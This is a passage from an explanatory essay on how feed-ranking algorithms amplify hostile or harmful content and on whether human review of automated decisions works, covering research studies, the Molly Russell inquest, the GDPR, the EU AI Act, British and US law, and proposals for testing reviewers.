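Staff found the problem through an audit that compared many posts with the reactions they drew, and they fixed it by changing a number in the formula. Moderators could not have made this correction, because angry reactions don't break any rules, and neither do most of the posts that provoke them.

### Engagement against stated preferences

Hostile posts might rank highly because people want them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's software would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then answered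 questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table shows how the software's selection differed from the one in order of time, measured in standard deviations:

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's or the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
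| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet chosen by the software looked angrier than a random one from the other list about 63% of the time. A difference of 0.06 would put the software's tweet ahead only about 52% of the time. So the software made feeds noticeably angrier but barely improved them in users' opinion, and its political choices were slightly worse than no ranking.

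The tweets the software chose made readers feel a little angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also a little happier. Twitter's tests had shown that people spent more time on the site when the software ranked their feeds, so a company that measured only time would have concluded that users preferred the ranking.

An obvious remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this by taking about 20 tweets for each person and keeping the ten that person rated highest. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But most of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The selection also made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side.

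When the researchers instead broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the selection did not become more one-sided. This suggests that a platform has to decide how much hostility to promote, because its users' preferences don't determine the amount. The evidence is tentative, because there were only 20 tweets to choose from and Twitter's software had already picked about half of them.

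The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study measured their feelings immediately after each tweet, so it couldn't show whether those feelings lasted.

### Experiments that changed the feed

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment, published in *Science*, that changed what 1,256 volunteers saw on X for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They did this without X's help, using a browser extension that identified posts expressing hostility to political opponents or contempt for democratic rules with a language model, then moved them up or down the volunteers' feeds. People who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt colder by about the same amount.

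Two points is a small change, but it came after ten days of use, and the researchers compare it to about three years of the long-term decline in how Americans feel about the other party. Nobody knows whether a year of the same treatment would increase the effect or people would get used to it.

In a longer experiment, published in *Nature* in 2026, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the ranked feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. According to Nature Asia, turning the ranking on made people use X more, shifted their policy priorities in a conservative direction and led them to follow more conservative activists. The ranked feed showed more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news outlets. But turning the ranking off barely changed the opinions of people used to it, or the accounts they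 followed.

The likely reason is that the ranking had already changed whom users followed. Suppose Owen finds three activists through the ranked feed and follows them. When he switches to a chronological feed, their posts still appear. Milli and colleagues had warned of this problem in their own study, since a user's choice of accounts partly depends on earlier recommendations.

The asymmetry may also explain an earlier negative result. In 2020, Guess and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users from ranked to chronological feeds for three months and found no significant change in how they felt about their political opponents. If the effects of ranking persist after it is switched off, this experiment could have missed them. That explanation is uncertain because the studies also covered different platforms and years. None of these experiments could measure how ranking changes what people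 write, though it seems to have changed what the Polish party wrote.

### Molly Russell

Experiments with adult volunteers provide little evidence about how a feed can affect a vulnerable child. The case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died in November 2017, is well documented. At the inquest in September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". He found that this content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way.

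In her last six months, Molly saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram. About 2,100 of them (13%, or 11 to 12 a day) were related to depression, self-harm or suicide, and she will have seen more such posts without reacting to them. Pinterest sent her emails suggesting more pictures about depression.

The coroner found that the platforms' algorithms had selected some of this material without her asking for it, and that this sometimes led to binges of such posts. The finding doesn't show how much the algorithms added to what she would have found through searches and the accounts she followed. An inquest in England also can't decide whether a company is legally liable.

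A ranking system can promote harmful posts without anyone intending it to. If a girl with depression saves one sad drawing, the software correctly predicts that she will save another. Each correct prediction gives it more evidence to show her similar posts, so her feed becomes sadder as she becomes sadder. A "not interested" button helps little, because the posts that harm her may be the ones that interest her.

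### Why moderators can't fix a pattern

A moderator usually sees one post at a time and applies a rule to it. In 2017 Instagram allowed posts about self-harm that didn't encourage it, partly so that people could describe their own experience and find support. Under that rule, a moderator would be correct to leave up a drawing of a girl crying, with a caption about being tired of everything. She could make the same correct decision about the next 2,000 posts, with no way of knowing that the software was sending all of them to one child.

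Removing more posts would help that child, but it would also take the drawing away from people who find it comforting or see only one like it a month. Stricter rules, such as Instagram's 2019 ban on graphic images of self-harm, can reduce the supply of the worst material, but they don't establish how many permitted posts are too many for one person. Reviewers would have to look at whole feeds to find that out. An auditor could sample teenagers' accounts, measure the share of posts about depression in each, and look for accounts where that share keeps rising. The platform could then limit the share in its ranking without removing the posts.

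Judgements of single posts can help to correct a pattern if the ranking uses them. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, the language model also judged posts one at a time, but the extension used its judgements to reorder the feed. X seems to be trying something similar with posts that fish for replies. According to Mick, X's Grok language model labels such posts, and X describes the label as stopping predicted replies from counting towards their score. The public code doesn't show whether this is switched on.

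### A label that the ranking ignored

Independent fact-checkers rated posts on Facebook, and the ranking system was supposed to move posts from people they had repeatedly marked for misinformation down the feed. In March 2022 The Verge reported, citing an internal document, that this had been failing for months. Engineers had noticed a surge of misinformation in October 2021. The software was spreading posts from repeat offenders instead of suppressing them, and views of the material rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The surge died down and came back several times before engineers fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The fault also affected posts that Facebook's systems had marked as probable nudity or violence.

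Facebook confirmed it had found inconsistencies on five occasions, but said they had caused only small, temporary increases in its figures, with no meaningful long-term effect. The two accounts may be compatible, because a 30% rise in views of a small category of posts could be hard to see in total views.

The fact-checkers had done their work correctly. More or better fact-checkers would have made no difference, because the error came after they rated the posts. They also had no obvious way to notice it, since they could see that a post carried their rating but not how many people the ranking system was showing it to.

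The same thing could happen on X without a malfunction. The 2025 code included four filters to remove posts that Grok had labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence, but all four were off by default. Bekavac and Mayer couldn't tell whether X had turned them on. They distinguish between features that exist in a system and features that affect what people see. A platform can test whether its labels have an effect by tracking the views of posts after they receive one. If a label should halve a post's audience but labelled posts keep spreading like similar unlabelled posts, the test would show within days that the label isn't working.

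### Moderators' accuracy and their replacement by AI

Platforms have published little about how often moderators are right. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that the company's review teams decided wrongly in more than one case in ten. In January 2025 the company, now called Meta, said that one or two in every ten of its removals might have been mistakes. The 2025 figure covers only removals, both automated and human. Neither figure shows what share of rule-breaking posts stayed up.

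Meta gave those mistakes as a reason to remove fewer posts and to replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users. In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to cut hundreds of moderation jobs in Britain and rely more on AI. It said that automated systems already made more than 85% of its removals. That figure measures how much of the work the software does, not how accurate it is, since software that removes too much could also make a high share of removals.

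At X, the language model Grok has taken over some decisions from older, simpler software. Bekavac and Mayer found that Grok attached 13 kinds of labels or other information to a post when that part of the system was on. The code doesn't define "spam", "slop" or "low quality", so outsiders can't check whether Grok applies these labels consistently. Human moderators can be inconsistent too, but they work from written rules that others can read and dispute. The researchers add that publishing Grok's instructions wouldn't fully solve this, because the model might label the same post differently the next time.

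AI reviewers are cheap enough to read every post in a user's feed, which no moderator has time to do. They could therefore look for the pattern that moderators couldn't see in Molly Russell's feed. As far as the code shows, X doesn't use Grok this way. Grok labels each post once, and the system reuses that label for every viewer, so the label can't reflect what else a particular person has been shown.

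Since August 2026, X has let people who post regularly download a file showing whether its systems have labelled their account or posts, according to Slashdot, so they can notice a wrong label and complain. Someone whose feed has gradually filled with jeers or sad drawings gets no such file, and complaining about individual posts will fail if the rules allow all of them.

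## Laws that require human review, and proposals to make it work

Britain's benefits department, Workday and Allegheny County have all answered critics by saying that people, not software, make the final decisions. In some countries that answer matters legally, because stricter rules apply to decisions made by software alone. Lawmakers and courts have therefore had to work out how much a person must do before a decision counts as human, but they have paid much less attention to whether that person's involvement improves the decisions.

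### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

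Article 22 doesn't apply if a person is properly involved before the decision, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does as little as the law allows, or to argue that the real decision happens somewhere else. If nobody was involved, the affected person may be able to ask for human review afterwards.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made the second argument. It sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights, calling them a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions, much as Workday now says about employers.

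The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the result. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ couldn't get an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one and the bank generally wouldn't know how the score worked.

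The ruling allows credit scores if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. It left the German court, which had serious doubts, to decide whether German law properly authorised them. But a company that sells scores can no longer assume that it falls outside Article 22 because its customers' staff are involved in the decision.

It may be hard to tell when a lender draws strongly on a score. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. The refusal rate alone can't show whether its loan officers are following the score or reading the files and reaching the same conclusion. The bank could find out by hiding the score for a random sample of these applications. If officers still refused 95 in 100, the score would be making little difference. If they refused only 60, the score would be determining the outcome for more than a third of the applicants. The ruling doesn't require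 such a test.

### When a loan officer's signature counts

Suppose Marta asks her bank for €8,000, her credit score is low and the bank refuses. Whether a person made that decision depends on what the loan officer, Jonas, did and was allowed to do:

| What happened | Did a person decide? |
|---|---|
| The bank's website refused Marta immediately | No |
| Jonas signed 300 refusals in an afternoon without opening the files | No |
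| Jonas read her file, but had no power to approve anyone with a low score | No |
| Jonas read her file, could have approved her, and decided that she couldn't afford the loan | Yes |
| Jonas had that power, but he and his colleagues refuse almost everyone with a low score | Perhaps, but the score may itself be an automated decision |

The middle rows follow guidance from Europe's data protection authorities. It requires review by someone with "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", as quoted by Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) adds that reviewers must check the system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. The last row follows from the SCHUFA ruling.

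A bank could also employ a careful reviewer and still refuse Marta automatically. If Jonas reads only the applications that score above a threshold, and hers falls below it, nobody reads it. The same happens to job applicants whom recruiters never see because the software didn't recommend them.

Marta can be worse off legally if Jonas really made the decision, because she then loses the right under Article 22 to demand another look, and the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" that goes with automated decisions. This makes sense if Jonas is likely to have caught any mistake. But under the guidance, the test is whether he had the power to change the decision and looked at it properly, not whether he is good at telling sound refusals from unsound ones. An officer who reads every file carefully could meet the test even if he adds more errors than he removes.

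### What overseers must be able to do under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further into what a reviewer needs. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those that filter job applications, assess people's creditworthiness or help to decide who gets public benefits. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to this must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

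- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

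Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but it only requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts this duty on the system's maker and doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. It also expects the duty to be hard to enforce. Awareness may not help much. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who had been warned that an AI could lead them to discriminate followed its recommendations as often as others followed those of a fair AI.

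In *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) find a related problem in how the Act divides the work of oversight. The maker identifies the oversight measures, and the organisation that uses the system carries them out and must appoint people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But a software company may not know that Jonas has two minutes per file, or that half of the bank's applicants are recent immigrants with short credit histories. The maker has to monitor the system after selling it, which may reveal some of this. Corrêa and colleagues want the two sides to work out the oversight together before anyone uses the system.

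None of Article 14 applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which blames late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, moved the dates:

| System | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
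| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A private employer that buys a hiring tool in 2026 and never significantly changes its design could therefore avoid Article 14 indefinitely. A welfare office with an equally old system would have to comply by August 2030.

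The same regulation also changed a requirement that affects review. Organisations used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding but, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

The other change should make audits easier. An auditor needs to know people's ethnicity to compare error rates between ethnic groups, but EU law normally restricts the use of that data. Makers of high-risk systems already had an exception for finding and correcting bias. The regulation extends it, under strict conditions, to organisations that use those systems and to makers and users of other AI. A city could use the exception to check whether its benefit score wrongly flags one group more often than another, but the regulation states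 that the extension creates no duty to run such checks.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), when it left the EU. A 2025 law replaced Article 22 of the British version with new rules. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. The rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

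A British bank can now generally let software refuse Marta without meeting one of the three EU exceptions. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The bank must tell her about the decision and let her make her case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change, from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

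This weakens the incentive to hire someone to sign refusals, because the bank no longer needs Jonas to make automated lending lawful. Some incentive remains, because a bank that can show meaningful human involvement avoids the four safeguards.

In March 2026 the ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), its draft guidance on the new test. The guidance is to inform a statutory code of practice. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that a reviewer needs real authority, an understanding of the output and the power to override it, and that approving outputs without examining them isn't enough. With Parliament's approval, a minister can change the test by issuing regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do or don't have meaningful human involvement.

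Many organisations probably fail the test now. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about their hiring software and found that they often relied on it without effective oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

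EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the guidance covers an "extremely narrow area", because it leaves out biased software when users review the output. Britain's fraud model for benefit advances might be an example. If caseworkers properly examine each flagged request, the final decision falls outside the rules, even if the model flags some groups too often. A claimant could use the reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling to argue that a flag that delays her money is itself a significant decision. British courts can consider that ruling but don't have to follow it.

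### New York City and Colorado

New York City's hiring law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The employer must have an independent bias audit done every year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

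An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% could therefore fall outside the law. That seems a mistake, because an audit is still needed to find problems that an interviewer who sees one candidate at a time would probably miss.

Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcing the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department relied mostly on complaints but had received very few, as might be expected when applicants who never received a notice may not know that software was used.

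Colorado's 2024 AI law set a wider test. As passed, it covered any system that was a "substantial factor" in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, including one that only assisted a person but could alter the outcome. People could appeal unfavorable decisions, with human review if technically feasible. In 2025, before the law took effect, legislators postponed it to allow time to renegotiate.

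### Green's case against oversight rules

The best-known critic of these rules is the American researcher Ben Green, who examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments permit faulty or controversial algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition solves the problem only if that person can notice and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
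3. People mostly can't do this.
4. The faults therefore remain.
5. The rules still make the algorithms look safe, so agencies adopt software they would otherwise have had to justify, and front-line staff take the blame when it fails.

Green concludes that oversight rules legitimise bad systems without fixing them.

The first premise describes Article 22 fairly well, since adding a person is one way to avoid its ban. The third is too strong as a general claim. Most bail judges did worse than the score they were reviewing, but Allegheny County's hotline workers caught many of the scores that a database fault had made too low. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) cites the hotline study as a reason to keep human oversight and implement it more carefully. Most of Green's argument needs only a weaker premise, that nobody should assume people can oversee these systems effectively.

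The fifth premise has the least direct evidence. Agencies and vendors do cite human decisions in their defence. But showing that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt bad software would require knowing what those agencies would have done without the rules. Some might have dropped the software, and others might have used it without a reviewer.

Green proposes that an agency first show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that there is evidence for the oversight it plans. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan before the agency used the system. Walter presents Green as wanting to abandon human oversight altogether, but the proposal is milder than that, and in practice Walter and Green want similar things.

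### Reasons for review besides accuracy

Green assumes in the second premise that review is there to correct mistakes. Corrêa and colleagues give two further reasons for it, accountability and empathy. One could add dignity, since Marta might reasonably want someone to listen to her before the bank turns her down, even if the answer stays the same.

One argument for human review is accountability, since people and companies can be held liable for harm and software can't. But it isn't clear that accountability requires anyone to review individual cases. The bank chose the software, set the threshold and decided how many files Jonas gets, so it can answer for the results without him. Naming him as the overseer could even make accountability worse. Corrêa and colleagues call appointed overseers the "last and weakest link" and warn that they may carry too much of the burden.

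Empathy is a stronger reason. Suppose Marta missed three payments last year while she was nursing her dying mother. The software counts the missed payments, but Jonas could recognise that they are weak evidence of whether she will pay next year. To do so, he would have to know about her mother, which is unlikely unless he talks to Marta or reads a letter from her.

The same applies to dignity, because a signature on a file that Marta never knew about doesn't give her a hearing. Ji similarly complains that work on oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system and neglects whether the person being judged can understand and question the decision. These reasons therefore support appeal much better than they support silent approval.

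Reviewing only appeals can also be more accurate than reviewing every decision. Suppose a bank's software gets 500 of 10,000 applications wrong, and Jonas corrects half of the wrong decisions he sees but wrongly reverses 5% of the right ones. If he checks all 10,000, 725 decisions end up wrong, as in the school counsellor's case. If he sees only 300 appeals, 120 of them from people who were wrongly refused, he corrects 60 refusals and wrongly reverses 9 of the other 180, which reduces the total from 500 to 449. He is equally skilled in both cases, but 40% of the decisions appealed are wrong, compared with 5% of all decisions.

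This only works if people who were wrongly refused are more likely to appeal than others, which depends on whether they know the reason and have time to object. Many Dutch parents in the childcare benefits affair were given no clear reason and had no fair rule to appeal to. Appeals also won't reveal loans that the bank should have refused.

### Proof that oversight works

For every high-risk use, Walter wants the AI Act to require a test of whether people can judge the software's advice and overrule it when necessary. The simplest test compares the results under human oversight with those the software would have produced alone. If people fail to prevent harm, or make it worse, the law should limit or forbid reliance on human oversight. An article in The Parliament Magazine goes further and proposes randomised trials as part of the checks a system must pass before sale. If the software has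 biases that reviewers can't prevent, nobody should use it in that form.

Both proposals were made before the Act was final, and Article 14 contains no such requirement. A maker has to show that people can effectively oversee the system, but the article doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch or a limit on how many correct outputs they may wrongly change.

Researchers and public bodies have tried parts of this. Amsterdam ran its welfare model with real caseworkers for a few months and dropped it when the results were poor, which is close to what Walter proposes. The trials in Dane County and Larimer County randomly assigned which cases came with a score. They tested whether the software helped the people making decisions, but could only estimate what would have happened if the software had decided alone. To measure that directly, a bank could let the software's decision stand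 in a random share of cases and have officers review the rest. This would be easier to justify for loans than for bail or child protection, though the bank still wouldn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### Tests and feedback for reviewers

An employer can also test reviewers with planted cases, as the European Data Protection Supervisor suggests. Airports do this with baggage screeners, whose X-ray machines sometimes display the image of a weapon that isn't there. A regulator could require such tests for people who review loans or job applications.

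Judging one person would take many planted cases. Suppose Jonas catches half of the planted errors and rejects 5 of 100 correct files. The true rate at which he overturns correct decisions could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. Even if he catches exactly half of all errors, he could be between 4 and 23 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, that ratio must be above 19 for his review to help, so the test can't show whether it does. Pooling results from 20 officers would measure the bank's whole procedure much more precisely, and that is probably what a regulator should care about.

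Feedback might make reviewers better. Walter describes a laboratory experiment he ran with Biermann and Horton in which people received advice from a biased algorithm. A simple explanation helped more of them to recognise the bias, but their decisions didn't improve on average. Feedback on their past decisions improved both their recognition of the bias and their decisions. The article in The Parliament Magazine reports another experiment, in which people didn't learn to disregard poor advice over several rounds, even with an explanation. People may therefore learn little from using a system for longer unless they also find out when they were wrong.

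Walter expects feedback to work best when the task, the software and the reviewer all stay the same. Feedback also requires knowing how decisions turned out. Jonas can learn that someone he approved stopped paying, but not that someone he refused would have paid every month. This feedback could teach him to refuse more people, because he hears about only one kind of mistake. Planted cases would help here too, since he could learn about both kinds.

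### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four conditions that a reviewer must meet for oversight to work. She needs enough power to change what the system does or the effects it has. She needs access to the relevant information about both the system and the case. She needs enough self-control to act on her judgement when she is tired, bored or under pressure. Her aims also have to fit the role, so that she is trying to prevent the harm that the oversight is for.

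The laws deal mostly with power and information, and less with self-control. Jonas's authority to approve Marta concerns power, and the AI Act's requirements on understanding and interpreting outputs concern information. Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias, but it sets no minimum time for a case and no limit on how long someone may review without a break. An employer could meet the self-control condition more cheaply with shorter shifts than with another training course.

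Fitting aims are harder to legislate for. If the bank pays Jonas by the number of files he closes, he has a reason to agree with the software however much he knows about it. Several professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A law can't make reviewers care about Marta, but it could ban pay by volume or protect reviewers who often override the software.

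The four conditions come from analysis, not a trial, and an organisation could meet them on paper without knowing whether its reviewers catch anything. They seem most useful for working out why a reviewer failed a test. The condition about information is also harder to meet than it looks, because Jonas can't spot unequal treatment of groups unless someone first does an audit and gives him the figures.
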